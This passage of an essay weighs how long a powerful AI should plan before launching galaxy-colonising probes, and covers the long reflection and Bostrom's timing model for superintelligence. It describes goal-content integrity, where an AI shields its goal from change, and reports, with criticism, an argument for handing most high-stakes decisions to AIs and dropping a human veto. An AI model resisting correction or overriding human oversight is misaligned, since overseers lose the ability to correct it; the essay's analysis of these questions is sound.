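He made an exception for the closest galaxies, and a formula from Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, shows why. For a trip of length $L$, a delay $d$ brings an earlier arrival if

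$$d < L\left(\frac{1}{v_1} - \frac{1}{v_2}\right),$$

where $v_1$ is the speed available now and $v_2$ is the speed available after the delay. If we ignore cosmic expansion, a probe at half light speed that becomes 0.1 per cent faster saves a million years only on trips of about 500 million light years or more. On shorter trips, the slower probe that left a million years earlier arrives first. But a sphere of that radius contains only about 0.2 per cent of the galaxies that such a probe can reach.

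As with Bostrom's trade, a yearly hazard of 0.1 per cent would make the justified waits much shorter. It would be worth waiting about three years to reach 0.3 per cent more galaxies, and about 3,600 years to increase speed from 50 to 99 per cent of light speed, which multiplies the number of galaxies by 36.

The AI might also find a better way to use the engine it already has. Cosmic expansion gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light could reach 86 per cent further by stopping every billion years to accelerate again. That is almost as far as a probe launched at 80 per cent of the speed of light can go without stopping. An AI that discovered this would have less to gain from waiting for fusion, although fusion probes that also made stops would still reach about four times as many galaxies.

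### Where more thought stops helping

The speed of light limits how much faster research can make a probe. On Sandberg's figures, a probe travelling at light speed could reach only about 50 per cent more galaxies than one travelling at 99 per cent of it. Sandberg also estimates that, at about 99.7 per cent of light speed, collisions with interstellar gas alone would heat a cube-shaped probe one metre across to the melting point of iron, though a long thin probe could go faster.

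Information has diminishing returns too. At the start, when the AI gave its design a 70 per cent chance of being sound, learning whether it was sound was worth 3. If earlier studies have raised that chance to 99 per cent, launching now is worth 9.8 and launching with perfect knowledge is worth 9.9. Further study can add at most 0.1, even if it would take as long as all the earlier studies combined.

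The AI can't answer some questions however long it thinks. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting measurements grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. If errors in forecasting a planet's weather doubled every two days, measuring the weather a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 40 days, because a millionfold increase is about 20 doublings. The AI could still predict the planet's climate, meaning the range of weather that its machines would have to survive. But more planning won't tell the AI whether a plan will work if the plan depends on the weather on a particular day a thousand years from now.

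Small chances of error also accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. If a plan depends on 100 steps, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 per cent. Armstrong and Sandberg recognise that their proposal depends on a series of technologies, but argue that it is robust because most steps have alternatives. In the 100-step example, a second, independent and equally reliable method for each step would raise the chance of success to 99 per cent.

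Backups help much less if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Armstrong and Sandberg allow for collisions with dust by sending 40 of the fastest probes to every galaxy. By their formula, a single probe has about a 1 in 31 chance of reaching the most distant galaxies, so the chance that at least one of the 40 arrives is about 73 per cent. If there were twice as much dangerous dust as they assume, that chance would fall to about 4 per cent. They think their dust estimate is probably too high, but Sandberg later noted evidence that interstellar space may contain more large grains than expected. The AI could spend a thousand years refining its plans with the wrong dust figure and never notice the mistake, while a few test probes that recorded their collisions might reveal it.

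## Should the system settle what it values before acting?

Test probes could reveal an error in the AI's dust figure, but not an error about what to fill galaxies with. Its goal in the opening case was to fill them with "something valuable". The AI can act on its present understanding of that phrase or use part of the planning phase to improve that understanding. Whether it has any reason to reconsider depends on the kind of goal it has.

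### Goals to protect and goals to work out

Suppose an AI's goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond, and it knows exactly what counts as diamond. Spending a century on moral philosophy wouldn't help it make more. If the philosophy has a 1 per cent chance of persuading it to make sculptures instead, the expected amount of diamond falls by 1 per cent. The AI judges its options by its current goal, so it counts this as a loss and has reason to avoid the philosophy. It also has reason to guard its goal against faults, tampering and clever arguments. Bostrom calls guarding a goal in this way goal-content integrity.

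An AI is in a different position if its goal is to do whatever is good, or to act for people who are unsure what they want. It can change its mind about how much pleasure or beauty matters and keep the same goal, as a doctor can change a treatment while still trying to cure the patient. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, quotes with approval a goal of this kind that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Anthropic hopes Claude will be good by the standard of a true, universal ethics, if there is one. If there isn't, it hopes Claude will follow any consensus that humanity's moral traditions would grow into. If there is no such consensus either, it hopes Claude will follow the ideals in Anthropic's own document, as people committed to those ideals would refine them.

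Even an AI with such an open goal shouldn't accept every change to its views. A manipulator or a fault in its reasoning could lead it to a conclusion that no good argument supports, so it has to revise its views for good reasons and resist all other changes to them.

### From a long reflection to a deep one

In *The precipice*, Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then take its time working out which future would be best, and only then build it. He called the middle stage the Long Reflection. In a reply to Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord said the Long Reflection would ideally last thousands of years and have no formal structure. He credits the messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society with great moral progress over the past three thousand years, and wants that process to continue. He also wants people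 to learn more science, so that they know what they could achieve and what they would have to give up.

The philosopher William MacAskill described a more organised version, the long reflection, in 2018 interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*. Ten billion people might spend 10,000 years, or perhaps a million, debating what is valuable. Meanwhile they would commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence, empathy and knowledge of the world. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill treated the long reflection as an ideal that was unlikely to happen. He suggested aiming for a world in which better norms and institutions tend to win out over time.

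MacAskill and Ord both left the final judgement to humans, at least at first. MacAskill thought AIs could supply arguments and even new kinds of moral experience, but he said it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell them to find out what is right and then do it. Ord imagined the reflection happening before anyone built a superintelligence, so that people could decide whether that risk was worth taking.

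*For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay by Bentham's Bulldog, gives AI a much larger role. It suggests that once AI can automate intellectual work, a few years of AI-assisted thought might achieve more than a thousand years of human thought. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, had already considered an extreme form of this idea. He cites an estimate that all human thought to date amounts to about 10<sup>36</sup> operations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10<sup>42</sup> a second, enough to match that total in a millionth of a second. But Stocker doubts that more computation reliably produces better philosophy.

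### Four steps in the argument

The case for reflecting first begins with past moral mistakes. MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, yet thought slavery was justified because it allowed some people to live well. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that earlier societies would have taken slavery or segregation with them if they had settled the galaxy, and that ours would probably take factory farming.

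This record is good evidence that our own moral views contain serious errors, but weaker evidence that a long period of thought would correct them. Ord himself says philosophy was only one of the causes of moral progress. We may also be overestimating that progress, since a society whose values had merely drifted would also see its ancestors as mistaken.

Acting on a mistaken moral theory could lose most of the attainable value. For example, *totalism* measures a population by its total welfare, while a *critical-level* theory subtracts a threshold from each person's welfare before adding up the results. For ten billion people with a welfare of 2 each and a threshold of 5, totalism gives a value of +20 billion and the critical-level theory gives −30 billion. If the critical-level theory is correct, a totalist who filled the galaxies with such lives would be doing enormous harm.

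Suppose the AI thinks totalism has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the critical-level theory 40 per cent. The values below are invented, except that Bentham's Bulldog suggests 1 per cent as a rough figure for how a totalist might rate the critical-level theorist's ideal world:

| Choice | Value if totalism is right | Value if the critical-level theory is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
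| Totalist's best world | 100 | −50 | 40 |
| Critical-level theorist's best world | 1 | 100 | 40.6 |
| Compromise world | 60 | 80 | 68 |
| Learn the right theory, then choose | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Learning the right theory would be worth 59.4 without the compromise, but only 32 with it. So the value of reflection depends on how good a compromise the AI can find without reflecting. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world would have less than a tenth of the value of the best one, which would make the third row useless here. The table also puts both theories on a single scale. If the AI multiplied every number in the critical-level column by ten, that theory would dominate the choice, and it is unclear how the AI could know whether to do so.

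Doing nothing isn't automatically safe either. *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) lists as possible errors both spreading wild animal suffering to the stars and failing to spread nature there if wild animals have good lives.

The third step is that delay loses little. MacAskill compares a civilisation that may last billions of years with a person choosing a career, for whom a proportionate delay would last a few minutes. The earlier estimates of cosmic expansion support this claim about the loss of galaxies, but it doesn't hold if waiting is dangerous or the system is impatient.

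The argument also depends on reflection improving the AI's views on balance. *For A Deep Reflection* defends this by arguing that if more reflection wouldn't help, we should probably want less of it, since we are unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount already. That seems absurd. But this supports only *some* extra reflection. A person choosing a career can benefit from another week of thought and still go badly wrong after ten years alone with the question.

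Let $q$ be the chance that the AI's present view is right, $c$ the chance that reflection would correct a wrong view, and $k$ the chance that it would corrupt a right one. Reflection makes the AI more likely to be right only if

$$(1-q)\,c > q\,k.$$

Suppose the AI's current view has a 50 per cent chance of being right ($q$), and reflection has a 10 per cent chance of correcting a wrong view ($c$) and a 5 per cent chance of corrupting a right one ($k$). Suppose also that acting on a wrong view loses 90 per cent of the value. Reflection then raises the chance of being right from 50 to 52.5 per cent, and the expected share of value from 55 to 57.25 per cent. At a yearly hazard of 0.1 per cent, that gain would justify up to about 40 years of reflection. If $k$ were also 10 per cent, reflection would not improve the chance of being right. An AI that was already 90 per cent likely to be right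 should reflect only if it was more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong view as to corrupt a right one.

### Handing the decision to AI

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions rather than just assist people, because they could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. They should also be willing to revise their values. An AI that locked in twenty-first-century morality would preserve its errors, just as an AI built in ancient Egypt would have preserved the moral errors of that time.

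Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions:

| Condition | What people should look for before handing over |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, from its behaviour when it could misbehave or from study of its internal workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and skill that philosophers' judgements and benchmarks could help to measure |
| No lock-in | Willingness to change its values in response to new evidence |
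| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for the decisions in question, and immense superiority to humans before it takes most of them |
| Testing | Good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, followed by a period of advising humans on larger ones |

The conditions on lock-in and coherence conflict unless someone can recognise a good reason for changing a value. Testing helps less than it seems to, because a company's accounts can reveal bad management but not a bad theory of population ethics. A panel of philosophers could judge whether an AI argues well, but they disagree about which conclusions are right.

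Bentham's Bulldog compares letting humans keep a veto over the AI to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison assumes that the AI has better moral judgment than people, which is in doubt. Anyone can verify that Carlsen wins his games, but there is no such record for ethics. A stronger argument against the veto is that people often ignore moral advice they find strange or demanding, so an AI that only advised them might change very little. This argument works only if the AI's advice is good.

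Another worry is that people would lose their say. Bentham's Bulldog suggests leaving humans in control of the solar system while AIs decide what happens further away, and notes that most future minds may be digital, with interests that a purely human government might neglect. Bentham's Bulldog also recommends a legal way for humans to take back control if the handover comes early. That would keep humans' options open only as long as the AIs obeyed the law or people could enforce it.

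### Holding the world still

Economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that irreversible change is a normal part of life. Many small choices push in the same direction, and within decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take a world government with far more intrusive powers than it would need to prevent nuclear war. People would also get used to a static society, and if a small group could veto the end of the reflection, the reflection might continue forever.

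Ord replies that he and MacAskill would delay only radical steps, such as building a superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until the reflection is over, not all new technology. This answers much of Hanson's objection but doesn't settle which steps are radical enough to delay. In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant proposes allowing any change that people could in principle reverse. Another answers that, with enough money and coordination, people could reverse almost anything except extinction.

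An AI that already controls a solar system can hold back its probes without setting up a world government. But if it acts on people's behalf, their society will change while it thinks, and they may no longer have the wishes it set out to interpret.

A disaster could also end the reflection early, so Ord proposes dealing with the urgent dangers first. Stocker doubts that this order can work, because removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, and creating one is the kind of momentous choice that the reflection was meant to examine. Dai thinks people can't make themselves safe until they have corrected many of their own flaws, such as being bad at philosophy, overrating their own competence and being easy to manipulate. If he is right, a long period of thought could go wrong even with every external threat removed.

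In an article that MichaelA quotes, Lukas Gloor argues that a future run by careful, open-minded altruists would already have avoided most of the worst outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from events passing a point of no return without such people in control. So a plan to reflect later has little option value unless the people who would do the reflecting are still in charge when the time comes.

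### Thinking without experience

Moral reasoning may also go wrong when it is cut off from experience. Stocker observes that Thucydides wanted to write a history for all time but could do so only because he lived through a particular war. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* thinks that errors build up over a long chain of reasoning, in ethics as elsewhere, and that the only way to catch them is to try things out in the world.

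A comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* gives the example of a school pupil who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for ten years, and discovers in her first month of work that she hates it. She chose wrongly because she could only imagine what the work would be like. An AI that tries to judge the worth of a galaxy full of digital minds has even less experience to go on.

The obvious remedy is to experiment on a small scale, with the AI helping to establish a few communities that live by different values and learning from what their members say after a century. This would also partly address the loss of experience during a fast, AI-run reflection, since faster computers can't give a person the experience of forty years of marriage any sooner. (A simulated person might have it sooner, but then the AI would need to know whether the simulation was conscious.) Such trials also have moral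 risks. Stocker asks what would follow if the reflection itself depended on creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs. The philosophers involved might then defend the practice, as Aristotle defended slavery.

### When reflection does not converge

MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view. If they didn't, he would suspect that there was no correct view. Stocker expects disagreement to last. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that some good ways of life exclude each other. For example, no society could fully combine the wide political participation that Athens offered its citizens with the discipline and military service that Sparta offered.

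Even if disagreement lasts, the reflection could expose factual mistakes and show which compromises are possible. MacAskill mentions dividing the universe among ten billion people, who could then trade with each other. He puts each share at perhaps a thousand galaxies, but Ord's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies would give each person two.

A harder problem is that the values a system settles on may depend on the procedure it uses to settle them. Someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy may end up with different values from someone who reads them in the opposite order, because what they read first shapes how they understand the rest. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of yourself would value. He finds it circular and indeterminate, because there are many ways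 to idealise a person and choosing among them already requires values. He also thinks the view makes people too passive, as if they could only discover who they would become and not help decide it.

Readers of *The Long (Self-)Correction* discuss whether a reflective procedure can be mistaken at all. One compares it to searching for the prime factors of an enormous number, where you may still have missed a factor after a century of computing with the best method you know. Another replies that the number has the same factors however you search for them, while a person's goal may be whatever the procedure produces, in which case the procedure can't miss it. The AI can't determine which view is right for ethics before it starts, so it would be unwise to treat the result of one procedure as final.

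The choice of procedure is also political, because whoever decides what the AI reads, whose wishes it consults and when it stops can influence the result without openly choosing it. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an international project, or a rule that leading AIs from different companies must agree before anyone acts on their plan, with investigators to look for collusion. Requiring agreement would make it harder for one company to impose its values, but the companies might have trained their AIs on similar texts, and people in all of them might share the same blind spot. Ord prefers to avoid a formal structure, partly because people could then notice slow-moving traps and escape them. Avoiding one spreads power more widely, but competition would make it harder for everyone to wait.

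### How much reflection is enough?

The simplest test is whether the AI's conclusions have stopped changing, but this is weak evidence on its own. Suppose the AI has gone 1,000 years without a major change of mind. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives it about a 50 per cent chance of going another 1,000 years without one. Its conclusions may also be stable because it has stopped looking for objections. To check, it could give its best arguments to a copy that starts from different assumptions and see whether the copy reaches the same conclusions.

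Agreement between several lines of reasoning is more informative if they are really independent. Take a question with two possible answers that seem equally likely at the outset, and three lines of reasoning that are each right 70 per cent of the time. If all three agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 93\%.$$

If the second and third repeat the first, the figure is still 70 per cent. A thousand copies of one AI might therefore be almost no more reliable than a single copy. Even with different AIs, the 70 per cent would be hard to justify, because nobody has an answer key for checking how reliable they are on these questions.

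The AI could instead estimate how much it is likely to change its mind. A coherent reasoner can expect its estimate to move by a certain amount, though not in a particular direction. The move matters only if it would change the AI's choice. If the AI is torn between two theories that recommend the same use of a galaxy, it can stop thinking about them, however uncertain it remains. If one more insight could show that its best plan is harmful, it has reason to continue even after centuries of agreement. This test bears most directly on the decision, but it requires the AI to forecast insights it hasn't had. After a long period without new insights, the AI could predict too little change just before it finds an argument that overturns its conclusions.

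A fixed deadline avoids that forecast and most directly addresses Hanson's fear of endless reflection. It also stops a group that benefits from the delay from seeking an extension. But a date chosen at the start can't reflect what the AI learns later, and it may interrupt a promising line of thought.

The best rule would probably combine these tests. The AI could decide whether to keep thinking mainly by forecasting how further thought would affect its choice. It could check that forecast against those of reasoners with different starting points, and set a deadline that it could extend only for reasons specified in advance. It would also need to decide beforehand what to do if it ran out of time. With the numbers in the population example, it could build the compromise world, which scores well on both theories. If it found no such compromise and divided the galaxies equally between the two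 ideal worlds, the totalist half would still be a harm under the critical-level theory.

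## When does the gain from planning stop covering the cost of delay?

So far the AI has compared launching at once with launching after a fixed wait, such as a century. A wait of 90 or 110 years might be better still. To find the best wait, the AI needs to know how fast its plan is improving and how fast the attainable value is shrinking.

### The rule for a single launch

In the simplest case, a lone AI does nothing but plan until it launches everything at once. Let $q(t)$ be its plan quality after $t$ years, and let $L$ be the loss rate, which combines lost resources, hazards and impatience. Acting at time $t$ secures

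$$V(t) = q(t)\,e^{-Lt}.$$

The rate at which this changes as the AI waits is

$$V'(t) = e^{-Lt}\,\big(q'(t) - L\,q(t)\big).$$

Inside the brackets, $q'(t)$ is what another moment of planning adds and $L\,q(t)$ is what it loses. Waiting pays as long as the first is larger, so the best switch point comes when

$$\frac{q'(t)}{q(t)} = L.$$

The AI should keep planning until the proportional growth rate of plan quality falls to the loss rate. If the loss rate is 1 per cent a year, a plan that would secure 50 per cent of the attainable value has to improve by half a percentage point over the next year to justify the wait. The date to stop planning does not depend on how much value is at stake. In a universe with ten times as many galaxies, both the gain and the loss from waiting would be ten times as large.

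A forester with a growing tree faces the same choice. If the timber will gain 6 per cent in value this year and money in the bank earns 4 per cent, she should leave the tree standing. Growth slows as the tree ages, and she should fell it when growth has dropped to 4 per cent. If she intends to replant, she should fell it a little sooner, because the old tree takes up ground where a fast-growing young one could stand. Likewise, if an AI's computers could be used for other valuable work after the launch, the AI should stop planning sooner than it would under the simple rule.

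The rule can mislead if the plan improves in jumps. Suppose plan quality would stay at 40 per cent for 1,000 years, and then an insight would raise it to 90 per cent. Growth is zero until the insight, so under the rule the AI should apparently launch immediately. But at a loss rate of 0.01 per cent a year, waiting for the insight secures $0.9 \times e^{-0.1}$, or about 81 per cent of the value, about twice as much as launching now. At 0.1 per cent a year, waiting secures only 33 per cent, so launching now is better. An AI that expects such a jump has to compare how much value it would secure by launching now and by waiting, because this year's growth doesn't reflect the jump.

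### Fast and slow returns to thought

Two invented curves show how much the answer depends on the way in which planning runs out of improvements. Plan quality starts at 20 per cent on both and approaches 100 per cent:

$$q_{fast}(t) = 1 - 0.8\,e^{-0.1t}, \qquad q_{slow}(t) = 1 - \frac{0.8}{1 + 0.1t}.$$

On the fast curve, the gap between the current plan and a perfect one halves every seven years. On the slow curve, it halves in the first 10 years, but the next halving takes 20 years and the one after that takes 40. Setting the proportional growth of each curve equal to $L$ gives the best waits:

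$$t_{fast} = 10\,\ln\left(0.8 + \frac{0.08}{L}\right), \qquad t_{slow} = 10\left(\sqrt{0.16 + \frac{0.08}{L}} - 0.6\right).$$

| Loss rate per year | Best wait, fast curve | Value secured | Best wait, slow curve | Value secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 12 years | 53% | 11 years | 45% |
| 0.1 per cent | 44 years | 95% | 84 years | 84% |
| 1 in a billion | 182 years | over 99.99% | 89,000 years | 99.98% |

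At a loss rate of 3 per cent, the best wait is almost the same on both curves, because plan quality initially grows by 40 per cent a year on each and the AI launches before the curves diverge much. At a loss rate of one in a billion, the best wait is almost 500 times as long on the slow curve as on the fast one.

Cutting the loss rate by a factor of a million, from 0.1 per cent to one in a billion, adds only 138 years to the wait on the fast curve but makes the wait about a thousand times longer on the slow curve. So even if the AI knew that delay would lose almost nothing, it would still have little idea how long to plan, because that depends mostly on how quickly the gains from further planning shrink.

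If the AI misjudges the curve, it may stop planning too early or too late, and at a very low loss rate stopping too early is much worse. If returns are slow but the AI believes they are fast, it stops after 182 years and secures about 96 per cent of the value instead of nearly all of it. If returns are fast but the AI believes they are slow, it plans for 89,000 years and loses less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the value.

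That comparison favours patience only if the loss rate is one in a billion. Suppose the AI has overlooked a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. It would have an 83 per cent chance of still being able to launch after 182 years, but practically none after 89,000. An AI that can't rule out such a hazard has a strong reason to avoid the longest waits, even if it is right about everything else.

### When people decide whether to launch an AI

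*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2026 working paper on what would be best for people alive today, studies a similar trade-off in detail. In the paper, people decide when to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom compares their position to that of a heart patient considering surgery. The operation might kill the patient, and surgeons may get better at it, but each month of waiting risks a fatal heart attack.

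In the basic model, Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a yearly death rate $m_0$ of 2.5 per cent. A successful launch reduces this to $m_1$, about 0.07 per cent, roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch kills everyone. The chance of failure starts at $p_0$ and falls as safety research progresses:

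$$P(t) = p_0\,e^{-kt}.$$

A person's expected remaining years of life, if the launch takes place at time $t$, are then

$$E(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\,\big(1 - P(t)\big)\,\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second counts the years after it, which a person gets only by surviving the wait and only if the launch succeeds. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should launch once the chance of failure has fallen to

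$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}.$$

This threshold doesn't depend on the initial risk. If research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is about 19 per cent. People who face a 5 per cent risk should therefore launch at once, while people who face an 80 per cent risk should wait almost 14 years for it to fall to 19 per cent.

Bostrom's results cover a wide range of initial risks and rates of progress. These are some of the best delays from the paper's tables:

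| Risk removed per year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | none | none | 58.1 years |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

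Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes too small to justify waiting longer. When it is very slow, most people would die of other causes before the research made much difference. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. For an initial risk of 80 per cent, Bostrom's formula gives a maximum wait of about 20 years, when research removes roughly 2.5 per cent of the risk each year. The same pattern applies to the AI and its probes, since the AI needn't wait long for a plan that improves quickly and gains little by waiting for one that barely improves.

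Impatience always gives the AI a reason to hurry, because it gets nothing of value until it launches. For the people in Bostrom's model, however, impatience can favour waiting, because they already have lives that the launch would put at risk. If they discount future years at 3 per cent, the centuries after a successful launch count for much less, while the danger of dying soon still counts almost in full. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch at once.

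The death rate may also change over time. Bostrom imagines that medicine is about to slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry less risk of death than waiting 10 years does today, so people could take the time for much more safety research. An AI that expects to become safer soon should likewise consider more than this year's loss rate, because waiting through a few dangerous years may be worthwhile if a long safe period follows.

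### A short pause after building

Safety research may also speed up or slow down. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only theory and weaker systems. Once they have built one, they can test it and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

One of his scenarios begins with a system that people have built but not yet deployed. The risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the following five years, and 2 per cent after that. The best pause is 0.3 years if the initial risk is 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent or more. Each pause ends exactly when progress slows, because research then no longer reduces the risk fast enough to justify waiting.

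In Bostrom's model, it is often better to build the system sooner, because progress is fastest once it exists. If the system would normally be ready in five years and the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best course is to have it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then deploy it. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't treat it as a policy recommendation, since a badly run pause could drive the work to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban.

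A fixed pause also can't be adjusted as people learn more about the risk. In another version of the model, they don't know the initial risk, and they test the system each time research has removed another fifth of the remaining risk. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe has a 30 per cent chance of failing the test. The best policy is to launch earlier after a run of passes and later after a run of failures.

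In one of the eight scenarios, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. In another, it lengthens the pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. Testing raises expected utility in every scenario, but never by more than 3.6 per cent. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. Such tests often can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

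### Whose losses count?

Bostrom's model counts human extinction as the death of everyone alive today and gives no extra weight to the loss of future generations. People in the model will therefore accept very large risks. If their only alternative were never to launch, launching would lengthen their lives on average at any chance of extinction below 97 per cent.

In the online discussion of the paper, several readers rejected this standpoint. Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive now care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. For example, they want their children to live happily, and they don't want the world to end. Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the standpoint all things considered, but that it may be one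 part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately.

A reader reran the basic model to see how much the best wait depends on whose interests count. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, people who care only about themselves should wait eight months and can expect to live another 1,120 years. If they would give up just a tenth of those years to make the launch safer for future generations, they can wait 11 years, about 16 times as long. The method is crude because it fixes the sacrifice in advance and doesn't estimate the value of future generations.

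A simpler model avoids the problem by counting only whether humanity survives to benefit from superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* attributes this model to D. Binder's 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which compares the background risk that builds up during the wait with the one-off risk of the launch. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is the same rule as for the lone AI, except that the chance of a safe launch replaces plan quality.

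If the background hazard is a constant $h$ and the launch risk falls at rate $k$, Binder's condition is satisfied when the launch risk is

$$P^* = \frac{h}{h + k}.$$

This threshold is almost the same as Bostrom's, but $h$ is now the yearly chance that humanity dies out, which is much lower than an individual's chance of dying. If, for illustration, $h$ is 0.1 per cent and research removes 10 per cent of the remaining launch risk each year, humanity should wait until that risk is about 0.9 per cent. That takes 29 years if the risk starts at 20 per cent, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model. So the dispute about the standpoint is largely about which loss rate to use. The AI with its probes is closer to Binder's case, because only the eventual outcome matters to it.

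### Investing first and switching at the end

So far, the AI has spent all its resources on planning before the switch point and all of them on acting after it. It could instead divide its sunlight between computers and launchers throughout. Whether it should depends on how the returns to planning and acting change with scale.

Suppose the AI starts with one unit of capacity, meaning machines and know-how that it can use for any purpose. It can invest this capacity, which then grows at rate $r$, or use it on the goal, where each unit produces one unit of value a year. After $T$ years, nothing more counts. If the AI invests everything until year $s$ and then uses everything on the goal, it ends up with

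$$V(s) = e^{rs}\,(T - s).$$

Postponing the switch makes capacity grow at rate $r$, but it uses up the remaining time at a proportional rate of $1/(T-s)$. The two rates are equal at

$$s^* = T - \frac{1}{r}.$$

The rule for a single launch applies here too, except that delay shortens the period for action instead of causing losses at a constant rate. If capacity grows by 5 per cent a year, the AI should switch from investing to acting 20 years before the end. With a horizon of 100 years, it invests for 80 years, increasing its capacity about 55-fold, and then produces 1,092 units of value in the last 20. Acting from the start would produce 100 units, and dividing capacity equally between investment and the goal throughout would produce about 224.

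Dividing capacity does so badly because the same choice is best for every unit at any given time. With $\tau$ years left, using one unit of capacity on the goal for a short period produces value at a rate of 1. Investing it instead creates new capacity at rate $r$, and each new unit can produce at least $\tau$ units of value before the end. Investing is therefore better whenever $r\tau$ is greater than 1, whatever the AI is doing with the rest of its capacity. The AI should invest all its capacity until $\tau = 1/r$, then use all of it on the goal.

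A loss rate brings the switch forward, because value produced late in the period then counts for less. The period of action becomes

$$T - s^* = -\frac{1}{L}\,\ln\left(1 - \frac{L}{r}\right).$$

At a growth rate of 5 per cent and a loss rate of 3 per cent, the AI should switch about 30 years before the end instead of 20. If the loss rate is as high as the growth rate, it should never invest. The formula also requires an end date, and an agent without one may never switch.

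This model fits factories and computers better than it fits plans. A better probe design makes every later launch more productive, as investment does, but a design can't keep improving by 5 per cent a year forever. Because the improvements will slow, the AI should stop working on the design sooner, even if it continues to build factories.

### Why the switch may be gradual

The all-or-nothing switch depends on constant returns, meaning that the last unit of capacity the AI uses on the goal must achieve as much as the first. Launches probably have diminishing returns, because the AI would send its first probes to the best targets and later ones would add less. Planning has a similar limit. Some reasoning steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so twice as many computers may not find the answer in half the time.

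Suppose that using all of this year's resources on the goal would produce 1 unit of value, while investing all of them would produce $M$ units later. If the AI uses a share $a$ on the goal and returns are constant, the total is

$$a + M(1 - a).$$

The AI should then invest everything if $M$ is above 1 and nothing if it is below. Now suppose that returns to acting diminish, so that a quarter of the resources achieves half as much as all of them. The total becomes

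$$\sqrt{a} + M(1 - a),$$

and the best share to use on the goal is $1/(4M^2)$, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. As the end approaches, $M$ falls because new capacity has less time to be useful:

| Later value of investing everything ($M$) | Share used on the goal, constant returns | Share used on the goal, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 0% | 6% |
| 1 | any share | 25% |
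| 0.7 | 100% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

If returns diminish, the AI acts a little even when investment is far more valuable, because the first few launches achieve so much for the resources they use. It then shifts resources gradually, keeping the last unit equally valuable in both uses.

The switch can become abrupt again if acting requires a large amount of resources upfront. Suppose the AI needed a giant launcher before it could send even one probe. A partly built launcher couldn't send any, and a trickle of early launches might not be worth the material. The AI might then keep its resources in planning for longer and build the launcher all at once.

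## How can a system tell whether another step of thought is worth its cost?

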